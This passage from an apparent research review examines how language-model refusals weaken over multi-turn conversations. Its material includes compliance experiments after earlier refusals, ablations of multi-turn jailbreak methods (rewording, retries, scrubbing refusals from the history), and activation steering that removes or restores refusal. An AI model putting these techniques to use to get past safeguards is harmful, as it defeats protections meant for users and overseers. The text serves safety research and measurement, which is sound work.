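If compliant replies encourage compliance, refusals might encourage refusal. But people who have turned down a large request are sometimes more likely to grant a smaller one, which psychologists call the "door-in-the-face" effect. Jordan tested whether nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show the same effect.

Each of the 60 final requests asked for one negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as airlines or funeral providers. The models received each request ten times in each of four conditions: alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after a larger version of the same request, and after a large request on an unrelated topic. The models at least partly declined most of the large requests. A reply counted as compliance only if two judges from other companies agreed.

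| Model | Asked alone | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
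| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate comparison. Its rates for the other conditions were within about two points of those in the table.

Refusing a larger, related request first raised compliance by 14 to 37 percentage points on four of Anthropic's models. It lowered compliance by 16 to 23 points on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no clear effect on the remaining two models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at almost the same rate when asked directly, but after refusing the larger request, Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.7%. The effect of an earlier refusal on one of these two models therefore doesn't predict its effect on the other.

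Unrelated refusals raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, had no clear effect on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered it by 12 to 31 points on the other five models. On every model, compliance was higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one, although the difference was too small to be sure of for GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan suggests that a model tends to stick to the position it took in its last reply. For instance, a model that declined to present a ranking as objective fact can give a single opinion without contradicting itself.

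Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 18 points on average, so the choice of baseline matters. After a related refusal, Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time, 16 points less than when it received the request alone but 13.5 points more than after a harmless question. A study that made only the second comparison would report that the refusal had made the model more compliant. The request alone is the right baseline for deciding whether a conversation makes a model less safe than a single-prompt test suggests. Comparing with a harmless turn helps answer a narrower question, whether a refusal has an effect beyond that of any earlier exchange.

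These results don't extend far beyond requests for opinions, which developers' policies often allow models to answer. When Jordan ran the same conditions on requests that models had sometimes refused in public tests of safety and over-refusal, no model complied significantly more after a related refusal. Opus 5's compliance, which had risen 36.5 points on the opinion requests, fell 13.3 points on these. With only 30 requests, though, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. The harmless question no longer lowered compliance either.

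Opus 5 plainly refused the larger request only 57.5% of the time. Otherwise it often gave part of the ranking, so some of its later compliance followed partial compliance rather than a refusal. Counting only the conversations with a plain refusal reduces its gain to 33.7 points. That figure is also biased, because it excludes conversations based on how the model behaved, and the remaining requests may differ from the rest. Jordan's main figures therefore include every conversation.

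Harmless earlier turns made no measurable difference in a separate experiment on fabrication. Eight models received instructions to always answer, followed by questions about things that do not exist. They declined to invent an answer 53.7% of the time without earlier turns and 54.3% of the time after three correct factual exchanges, with 637 samples per condition. A sample of that size could miss an effect of about 5 points in either direction. The result is also weak evidence about refusals, because making up facts is a different failure from granting a harmful request.

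### Order and position

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct tests on conversations that ended in prohibited answers. They divided each dialogue history into "scenes", altered the scenes in several ways, and kept the final request unchanged.

Shuffling the scenes lowered compliance on average across three random orders. This is their cleanest test, because a shuffled history has the same length and almost the same words as the original. The result rules out any explanation based only on the amount of earlier text. But shuffling also makes the conversation confusing, so a model might comply less simply because it is no longer clear what the user wants.

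Cutting every scene to 30% or 50% of its text also lowered compliance. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect accumulates, though the cuts reduced content and length together. When they dropped the early scenes, keeping the last two scenes produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. If each turn added to the pressure on the model, two scenes should have produced at least as much compliance as one. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes noise once its opening is gone. That could be right, but it differs from accumulation because it makes a turn's effect depend on which other turns are present. The paper's text gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a small difference between one scene and two might not replicate.

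Inserting a refusal lowered compliance wherever it was placed. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. The late effect is consistent with models giving more weight to recent messages. The effect of replacing the opening is harder to interpret, because this change adds a refusal and also removes the set-up for everything that follows. Repeating both tests with a neutral message in place of the refusal would show how much the refusal itself contributed.

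The choice of conversations may matter more than any of this. The histories seem to come from conversations that had ended in compliance. If so, nearly any change would probably lower compliance, because histories selected for producing compliance leave little room for it to rise. Researchers could address this by rerunning the original histories unedited, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* did, and comparing the edited versions with the reruns. They could also make the same edits to conversations that ended in refusal. If shuffling those histories made the model comply more often, the order of the scenes would matter in some general way, and the drop in compliance after shuffling the successful histories would partly reflect how the researchers picked them.

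### How many failures need the history

Li, Zhang and colleagues write that the collapse of refusals "fundamentally relies on cumulative autoregressive conditioning across turns", which is a stronger claim than that history affects failures. Their main evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time to see how much each contributes. They ran it on Llama-3-8B with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as a failure if any reply within the turn limit received the judge's worst score.

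Removing the conversation history, so that the model received every message as if it were the first, cut the failure rate by 25.5%. Removing each of the other parts tested cut it by 11.6% to 19.7%.

The complete method produced failures on 94.0% of the JailbreakBench requests, apparently with the same model. The paper describes the 25.5% as a drop in the failure rate, which suggests percentage points and would leave 68.5% (94.0 − 25.5). If it is instead a proportion of the original rate, 70.0% remains (94.0 × 0.745). Either way, more than two thirds of the requests still produced failures without any conversation history.

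Most of these failures therefore did not depend on accumulated history. The researchers' measurements inside the model fit this conclusion, since most of the movement away from refusal came at the first turn. The version without history still reworded and framed each request and made repeated attempts, so the resampling objection applies to it. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for multi-turn methods in general, which usually combine the choice of messages, the use of earlier replies and the number of attempts.

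The history still made a substantial difference. Without it, refusals held for only about 31.5% of the requests. If every refusal that failed without the history also failed with it, adding the history broke roughly four fifths of the refusals that had held. The ablation supports the claim that history adds about 25 points to an already high failure rate, which is much weaker than the claim that failure relies on history.

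Even the 25 points may not apply to ordinary conversations. In the complete method, the researchers put harmless text in the history in place of the model's refusals. A person using a finished chat product usually can't do that, so the refusals stay in the conversation. The same paper found that refusals in the history lower compliance, so an unedited history would probably have added fewer than 25 points.

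A better test would vary the wording and the conversation history separately. It would give the model each request in plain and reworded form, with and without the earlier conversation, and allow the same number of attempts in all four cases. If failures depended on the accumulated conversation, the model would fail on reworded requests without history about as rarely as on plain ones. In the ablation, the failure rate for reworded requests without history was about 70%, but there is no matching figure for plain requests repeated the same number of times, so the ablation cannot show how much of that 70% comes from the wording and how much from repeated attempts.

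## Tracking refusal inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's weights can check whether an internal measure of refusal falls as a conversation gets longer. A fall could be an early sign that refusals are weakening, before the replies change. But the measure comes from single prompts, so it may not measure the same thing ten turns into a conversation.

### Taking the reading

The procedure has five steps:

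1. Collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, each as the first message of a conversation.
2. Compute the refusal direction, or train a probe, at many layers and token positions.
3. Choose one layer and one position using prompts left out of step 2, and keep both fixed from then on.
4. At each turn, run the model on all the text so far and record the projection, or the probe's output, at that layer and position.
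5. Compare these readings with the averages for refused and answered single prompts.

The last step is necessary because a projection of zero has no special meaning. In the earlier two-number example, refused prompts averaged 4.6 and answered prompts −0.4, so a reading near zero was typical of an answered prompt. In another model, or at another layer, both averages might be well above zero. Rescaling makes the readings easier to interpret:

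scaled reading = (projection − answered average) / (refused average − answered average)

A typical refused prompt then scores 1 and a typical answered prompt scores 0. In that example, the request's projection fell from 4.0 to 1.8, so its score would fall from 0.88 to 0.44.

Arditi and colleagues chose the layer by how well the direction controlled refusal, whereas *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) picks the layer with the widest gap between the average projections of refused and answered prompts. The projections separated the two groups cleanly at that layer, but removing the direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests only from 68% to 20%. A direction can therefore separate prompts well without capturing everything that makes the model refuse. A choice based on control also depends on the test. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Joad and colleagues chose one layer and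 token for removing the direction and a different layer and token for adding it.

The token position affects what the reading measures. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, build on a finding by Zhao and colleagues about two neighbouring tokens. At the last token of the user's message, activations group prompts by whether they are harmful, regardless of how the model responds. At the marker that closes the message, they group prompts by whether the model refuses. A researcher who reads the wrong token could mistake a change in the subject of the conversation for a change in refusal. The closing marker is also the same token at every turn, unlike the user's last word.

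Tracking refusal in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply, takes more than one measurement. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that these models' refusals depend on both the activations and the written reasoning, so a single projection taken before the reasoning starts misses the effect of the reasoning.

### A projection that falls at every turn

The main evidence for steady drift comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues. They provoked failures in Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several turns and projected its activations onto the refusal direction. These are their figures for the final layer, with the size of each step worked out from them:

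| Reading | Projection | Fall since the last reading | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no conversation | 2.35 | | |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | 2.22 | 94% |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Turn 3 | −0.0081 | 0.0881 | 4% |

The projection never rises, so the drift is monotonic. But about 94% of the fall occurs at the first turn, when there are no earlier turns to influence the model. The value of 2.35 is for the plain request, whereas the first turn already contains a reworded and reframed version. Most of the fall therefore reflects the difference between these two texts, and only the remaining 6% could reflect the growth of the conversation.

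That remainder is hard to assess, because the paper doesn't report the number of conversations, the spread of the readings or the token position. Three readings in random order would form a falling sequence one time in six. The user's messages also changed from turn to turn, so even a reliable fall after the first turn might come from the new wording rather than the conversation history.

The researchers also designed their procedure to encourage "near-monotonic progression" away from refusal, and it corrected course when the model moved back toward refusing. A monotonic drift in these conversations is therefore weak evidence that ordinary conversations drift monotonically.

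The choice of layer is another problem. The refusal signal for plain harmful requests peaked around layer 12 of the model's 32, and the gap between the methods the researchers compared was also widest there. After trying each layer, Joad and colleagues chose layer 12 for removing the refusal direction from this model. The final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so a reading there just before the reply may show little more than that the model is about to begin with something other than a refusal. Turn-by-turn figures for layer 12 would be more useful.

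A projection near zero doesn't seem to be necessary for failure either. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared their procedure with two earlier ways of provoking failures, and even the strongest conversations from the earlier methods kept clearly positive projections. On this model, those methods still produced failures on 85.5% and 79.0% of the requests in one test set, compared with 89.0% for the new procedure. These differences in failure rate are small compared with what the paper presents as a large difference inside the model. The researchers also write that failure does not require gradual erosion.

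A low projection isn't a reliable sign of failure, because harmless conversations have low projections too. Li, Zhang and colleagues concede this, giving technical discussions and creative writing as examples, and conclude that a threshold on the projection would not be enough to detect a problem. Even without a failure, the projection should fall when a user moves from a harmful request to a harmless one.

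*ALTSTEER* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation history, because it tests the same harmful requests alone and after a harmless question on a related topic, which the model answers. A refusal signal passed its threshold for 93.0% of the requests alone and 89.5% after the harmless exchange. One ordinary exchange made little difference, but two turns are too few to show a slow decline. Counting how often the signal passes its threshold can also miss cases where it weakens but stays above the threshold.

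### Reading the same reply with more history

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) measured the same text with different amounts of conversation history before it. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with "circuit breakers", a defence that retrains a model so that harmful content produces very different activations and interrupts the output. They used five manually written conversations that had ended with the circuit-breaker version giving a prohibited reply.

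For each model, they trained a probe on the tokens of harmful and harmless replies to single prompts, using 2,400 prompts and replies of each kind. The probes classified 99.7% of held-out tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. They seem to have split the training and test data by token rather than by reply. If so, tokens from the same reply could appear in both sets, which would make the scores higher than they would be on entirely new replies.

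The researchers then ran the models on the last reply of each conversation several times, first with only the user's final message before it, then adding one earlier turn at a time until the whole conversation was included. Each time, they measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe labelled harmful. The share tended to fall as they added earlier turns, and in four of the five conversations the sharpest fall usually came with the first added turn.

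These results show that the same words can produce different activations after different histories. They don't show that the model drifted from turn to turn, because every reading concerns the last reply. The researchers first added the turn just before the final message, and that message often makes little sense without it. Part of the sharp fall could come from the message becoming understandable. Measuring drift would have required readings from each turn as the conversation went forward.

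They also took their readings from a prohibited reply that the model had already written, whereas the model decides whether to refuse before the reply or in its first few words. A lower harmful share is consistent with the model no longer treating its output as prohibited, but it does not show how close the model was to refusing.

Three variations help to show which parts of the input matter:

- When a plain statement of the harmful request replaced the whole conversation, the harmful share rose considerably.
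- When the whole conversation stood inside one user message, the results were nearly identical to those for the normal format. The markers that attribute earlier replies to the model therefore made almost no difference.
- When the researchers stopped the model from drawing on its own earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely changed in others.

The second result suggests that the effect comes from the content of the history rather than its division into turns. The third result is mixed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages mattered most in the conversations where removing the model's replies made little difference. Five conversations are too few to tell which pattern is more common. All five also ended with the model complying, so they don't show whether the readings would differ in conversations where it refused.

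Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that their probe may capture the model's own notion of harmfulness or some other difference between the training data and the conversations. The probe's high accuracy doesn't settle this, since it applies only to single prompts. A two-label probe has to label every token, even in kinds of text it never encountered in training. It would help to test the probe on the same prohibited reply after an unrelated harmless conversation. If the share of tokens labeled harmful fell just as much, the probe would be responding to the presence of a history rather than its content.

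### Whether the measure keeps its meaning

A direction fitted on single prompts can even reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, gave the model each question with each answer, and fitted a direction that separated true answers from false ones. At each turn, they then calculated a margin:

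margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

The margin is positive when the direction still ranks true answers above false ones, and negative when the order has reversed.

In a warm-up test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Within three turns, the "factuality" direction had reversed, and so had an "ethics" direction fitted the same way. One explanation is that these directions had only ever represented which answer was appropriate for the model to give, rather than truth or ethics. The researchers therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day examples in the training data, so that it would work with or without the opposite-day instruction.

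The improved direction also reversed in two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it made mystical claims about chakras. It reversed only for questions on the conversation's topic and stayed roughly stable for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

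Replaying a script from another source had much the same effect as a live conversation, as one would expect if the model's state depends only on the text. When the script was an argument between two sides, the measure swung back and forth as the model played each side in turn. Adding one turn to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, partly reversed the change. Stories presented as fiction had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model played a part.

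Lampinen and colleagues did not test a refusal direction, so their results are a reason for caution about refusal measures but don't show how those measures behave. The oscillation shows that an internal measure can rise and fall over a conversation. If a refusal measure behaves similarly, a steady decline may reflect a user who pressed the same way throughout, and the measure might recover after one different message.

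The reversal also means that a refusal projection may fall either because the model has become less likely to refuse or because the direction has stopped tracking refusal. The stable results for general questions suggest that researchers can't rule out the second explanation just by checking, late in the conversation, that the direction still separates unrelated harmful and harmless prompts. A direction can keep working on unrelated material and fail on the topic under discussion.

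### Several refusal directions

A single projection can also miss some refusals. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unfinished questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than directions from different groups were. This report covers only refusals of requests that a policy prohibits, which make up only some of the 11 categories, so the directions relevant here probably vary less.

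Suppose two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If an activation moves 2 units back along the first, its projection on the second falls by 1. A study that tracked the second direction would therefore report half the drift of one that tracked the first, even with the same model and conversation.

A model's reason for refusing can also change during a conversation. It might first decline because a request is dangerous and later because it lacks the details to help. Its projection on the safety direction could then fall even though it still refuses. When Joad and colleagues removed that direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests in the test set's non-safety categories, such as incomplete requests.

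Pushing activations along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. So even if an experiment controls refusal with one direction, that doesn't show it's the only direction worth tracking.

### Refusal that the model computes but does not express

A high projection does not guarantee a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, altered activations directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added a direction associated with a compliant character and then tried to bring refusals back. The results for Llama cover 313 harmful requests:

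| Change to the activations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Compliant-character direction added | 1.6% |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at an early layer | 2.6% |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at one late layer | 42.8% |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at two late layers | 65.5% |
| Same, with the character direction removed at the layer where it was added | 96.8% |
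| Same, with the character direction removed two layers later | 85.9% |
| Same, with a random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% |

Strengthening refusal early in the network had almost no effect, while strengthening it late partly worked. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the compliant character stops it from affecting the reply. The recovery to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers removed a component at the same layer where they had just added it. The 85.9% result is more informative, because the layers in between had already processed the altered activations. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Removing the character direction two layers later raised it to 75.7%, while removing a random direction left it at 32.3%.

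The refusal signal at an early layer could therefore stay high while the model grants the request, so a study that found no drift there could not rule out that refusals had weakened. Readings from several layers, including late ones, would show where the signal fades. The refusal direction was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, which separates a model's default assistant character from other characters. Drift along one therefore does not necessarily mean drift along the other.

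Zhong and Li changed the activations by hand, with no conversation involved. Their experiment shows that refusal can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that this happens as a conversation grows. Also, most of the refusals Llama lost were not replaced by compliance. With the compliant character added, they classed 56.2% of its replies as degenerate (incoherent or otherwise broken) and 42.2% as getting past the refusal.

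### Controls for a claim of drift

A convincing claim of drift needs matched harmless conversations for comparison, because some internal measures change in every conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested six models that used tools to carry out tasks. They fitted a direction in the models' activations to separate harmful steps from harmless ones, then added up the movement along it over each task. Harmless steps also caused small movements along this direction, which accumulated.

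The two-number example shows how a steady fall in the projection can be misleading. Suppose each harmless turn moves the activation by (−0.5, 0). With the refusal direction r = (3, 4), the projection falls by 0.5 × 3 / 5 = 0.3 per turn. After ten turns, it has dropped from 4.0 to 1.0, even though nothing in the conversation had to do with refusal.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by removing the part of the direction that points along the average harmless movement. In the example, this leaves (0, 4). Harmless turns no longer affect the reading, while the averages for refused and answered prompts still differ, at 2 and −2. They also remove the main ways harmless steps vary around their average.

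They measured the benefit with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In tasks where only about a quarter of the steps showed any sign of harm, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98, depending on the model. In tasks where every turn advanced the harm, the uncorrected direction already separated harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly. The correction therefore matters most in long conversations with few harmful turns.

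A harmless conversation may itself make a model less likely to refuse. Subtracting all the drift that harmless conversations cause in the activations could remove this effect along with the irrelevant movement. It's better to report results with and without the subtraction, and to check the refusal rate after the harmless conversations too.

One harmless comparison measures the refusal projection on harmless requests. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), the projection fell for harmful requests as the model's reasoning text grew longer but hardly changed for harmless ones, where it may have had less room to fall. A stricter comparison puts the same harmful request after a harmless conversation of equal length, as Husieva and Alvarez did with filler turns.

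Husieva and Alvarez also refitted their directions late in the conversation, which helps distinguish a signal that has weakened from one that has moved. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three ways of provoking failures. They fitted one direction to single prompts, one to the same requests after filler turns, and one to the final turns of full conversations, both harmful and harmless. They tested each direction on requests from a different collection.

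Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns, and the direction fitted to the final turns separated them best. The harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with a direction that separated successful attempts from failed ones, which the researchers used as a stand-in for refusal. They conclude that models fail for some reason other than ceasing to represent a request as harmful.

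This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose probes labelled fewer tokens harmful as the history grew. But those probes were trained on single prompts and applied to the model's final reply, whereas Husieva and Alvarez fitted new directions and mostly applied them to the user's message. Both results could hold if the information remains but moves to a direction that a single-prompt probe misses. The studies also differ on whether the division into turns matters. Putting the conversation into one message barely changed the readings in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, but it generally made harmful and harmless conversations harder to separate in Husieva and Alvarez's.

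The rising separation may have simpler explanations. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, which would make them easier to classify regardless of the earlier turns. A direction fitted to the final turns might also pick up the style of the method that produced them. Consistent with this, directions worked best on conversations produced by the same method as those they were fitted to, and transferred unevenly to conversations from other methods.

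To apply this control to refusal itself, a researcher would compute a new direction by comparing late turns where the model refused with late turns where it answered the same request. If the projection onto the original direction falls but the new direction still predicts refusals well, the original direction probably no longer tracks refusal. The comparison needs many late refusals and many late answers, so it can't be done with a test in which nearly every conversation ends in failure.

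Neither of these controls shows that the drift affects the replies, so the claim also needs a causal test. The simplest version restores the early projection at the later turn t and checks whether refusals return:

new activation = activation(t) + (projection(1) − projection(t)) × r / |r|

In the two-number example, the late activation (3, 0) has a projection of 1.8, compared with 4.0 at the start. Adding 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (4.32, 1.76), which brings the projection back to 4.0. If the fall along r caused the model to stop refusing, this change should make it refuse more often.

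A direction can predict failures in several models without controlling refusal the same way in each, so good prediction can't replace this test. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a low projection onto the refusal direction predicted unsafe tool use in every model tested, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful prompts in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma.

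A more thorough intervention replaces the whole activation. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) took 13 cases in which a model refused one wording of a message but not another that made the same claim. They replaced the second wording's activations with those from the refused wording, at one layer and over the last 21 tokens, and the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. Replacing a late turn's activations with an early turn's in the same way would show whether the late activations are responsible for a lost refusal, but not whether the refusal direction in particular is responsible, because the rest of the activation changes too.

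Each of these tests needs two controls, one using changes of the same size in random directions and one using activations from harmless prompts. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), replacing whole activations restored refusal completely, but it did so even when the replacements came from harmless prompts, so the recovery came from general disruption. Researchers should also count incoherent replies separately, as Zhong and Li did, and check that the model still answers harmless requests.

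The test has to take place late in the conversation, because an intervention's effect can change as the conversation goes on. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma toward answering "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same direction made Gemma answer "no" more often. After the conversation about consciousness, it still pushed Gemma toward "yes".

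## Telling a gradual change from a sudden one

A steady change inside the model can produce a sudden change in its replies, and sudden changes in individual conversations can average out to a smooth curve. A refusal curve alone is therefore weak evidence of what happened in any single conversation.

### How a steady rise becomes a sudden switch

Suppose the log-odds of compliance are −6 before a conversation starts and rise by 1 at every turn. The probability of compliance is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)):

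| Turn | Log-odds | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 73% |
| 9 | 3 | 95% |
| 11 | 5 | 99% |

Each turn adds the same amount to the log-odds of compliance, but the probability of compliance rises by only 4 percentage points between turns 1 and 3, compared with 46 between turns 5 and 7. If the model always gives the more likely reply, it refuses through turn 5 and complies from turn 7.

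If each reply is sampled independently at these probabilities, about half of all conversations show a single switch from refusal to compliance over the first 11 turns. A single switch in the labels is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

The speed of the change depends on how much each turn adds to the log-odds. Going from 5% to 95% takes about 59 turns if each turn adds 0.1, six if each adds 1, and two if each adds 3. No natural boundary separates gradual from sudden, so a claim of sudden change should give the measure used and the number of turns the change took.

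### How abrupt changes average out

Averaging can cause the opposite error by making sudden changes look gradual. For example, 1,000 conversations could each go from certain refusal to certain compliance in a single turn. If 47 of them have switched by turn 3, 500 by turn 6 and 953 by turn 9, and the totals at the other turns also match the table, their average is exactly the curve in the table. Measuring the average more precisely would not distinguish these conversations from ones that each changed gradually.

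Drawing several replies from the same point in each conversation would distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. Suppose a researcher draws two replies from each conversation history at turn 6. If the change is gradual and each reply has a 50% chance of complying, the two replies agree half the time. If the change is sudden, they always agree, because each conversation has either switched to compliance or not. With 100 replies per history, every gradual conversation would show a compliance rate near 50%, while the sudden ones would show either 0% or 100%.

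Lining up the conversations at their first failure and averaging the turns before and after doesn't solve the problem. Compliance always jumps from 0% to 100% at that point because the researcher defined it as the first compliant reply. The alignment is useful only for a measure that wasn't used to choose the point, such as the projection or a second set of replies.

An abrupt change can also happen without a special mechanism. Suppose a model has a constant 5% chance of complying at each turn until it first complies, and that reply then raises the chance to 95% for every later turn. Each conversation changes suddenly at a random turn, with no build-up. The average compliance rate across conversations still climbs gradually, from 5% at turn 1 to about 38% at turn 10 and 61% at turn 20. The forged-reply experiments make some feedback of this kind plausible, though the effects they found were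 far smaller.

### Belief dynamics

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula in which log-odds rise as the input grows. They treat a language model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, for instance that it should answer as a particular character or that it should answer as usual. Each example of the character's answers in the input is evidence for the first hypothesis. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence multiplies the odds and therefore adds to the log-odds:

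log-odds of the behaviour = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The discount α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. The remaining term covers activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations. In that term, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit.

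The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero and the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(b + a × m) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With b = −6, γ = 1, no steering and no discount, N* is 6, as in the table above. A discount of α = 0.5 raises N* to 36, and the probability then reaches 5% at 9 examples and 95% at 81. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would lower N* from 36 to 16, so a small amount of steering can greatly change when the behaviour appears.

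The main tests used five sets of yes/no questions about whether a statement was something the model would say. Three sets covered psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic traits, and two covered nihilistic views. Bigelow and colleagues put up to 128 questions in the input, all answered in character, and recorded the probability that the model would answer the next one in character. The correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also fitted other traits and a task with deliberately swapped sentiment labels.

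The tests did not measure refusal. Earlier research on provoking failures with many examples had used the trait questions, but the models only had to choose an answer, not decide whether to decline a request.

The correlation of 0.97 mainly measures how well the researchers could predict the effect of steering on a curve they already knew, because they fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the crossovers at others. They did not use the first few turns of a new conversation to forecast when it would change. Correlation also ignores constant errors of scale, so it would still be 0.97 if every predicted crossover were doubled.

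The result also does not settle whether single conversations change gradually. Each data point averages over 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data. The average could be smooth even if each sequence switches abruptly, provided they switch after different numbers of examples.

The formula can explain how refusals begin to weaken only if we also assume that the user's messages count for more than the model's refusals. All the examples in these experiments favoured the same behaviour, whereas a conversation in which the model keeps refusing is full of examples of refusal, which by the formula should lower the log-odds of compliance. Li, Zhang and colleagues give a Bayesian reading of this kind, in which safety training sets the starting odds and the conversation supplies evidence against refusing. They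 offer it as a way to think about their results and don't fit it to data.

A good fit doesn't show that models update beliefs, either. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the formula to Llama-3.1-8B as it read sequences of words. Each sequence came from a random walk around a hidden grid or ring of words, and the model had to predict a word next to the current one. Copying word pairs seen earlier would produce some of the same sudden improvement as working out the layout, and the paper concluded that both processes contribute. A rising S-shaped refusal curve would be similarly ambiguous, since a model might be copying its last few replies or inferring what kind of conversation it is in.

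### Competition for attention

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) instead analysed part of the network's mechanism, a simplified version of a single attention head. The head averages the vectors of earlier tokens, giving more weight to those most relevant to the current token. The next output is the token with the largest dot product with that average.

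Call the prompt A, desirable output B and undesirable output D. Output starts well and then tips when two conditions hold:

A · B > A · D

B · D > B · B

The first inequality means that the prompt favours desirable output. The second means that desirable output, once it fills the context, favours undesirable output more than it favours itself. Every good token then dilutes the prompt's influence and moves the average closer to the point where D wins. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the number of good outputs before the change, which for a single prompt vector is

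n* = ((A · B − A · D) × e^(A · B / T)) / ((B · D − B · B) × e^(B · B / T))

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction is the prompt's pull toward good output, and the bottom is the pull of each good output toward bad output. The exponentials weight each pull by the attention it receives, and T is a constant that sets the scale.

For example, let A = (1, −1.8), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.2, 0.5). The prompt favours good output by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each good output favours bad output by 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Because A · B and B · B both equal 1, the exponentials cancel and n* = 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which rounds up to 4. After each good output, the balance in favour of B falls from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1 (before dividing by the number of tokens). The fifth output is therefore bad because a steady change has crossed a threshold, as in the log-odds example.

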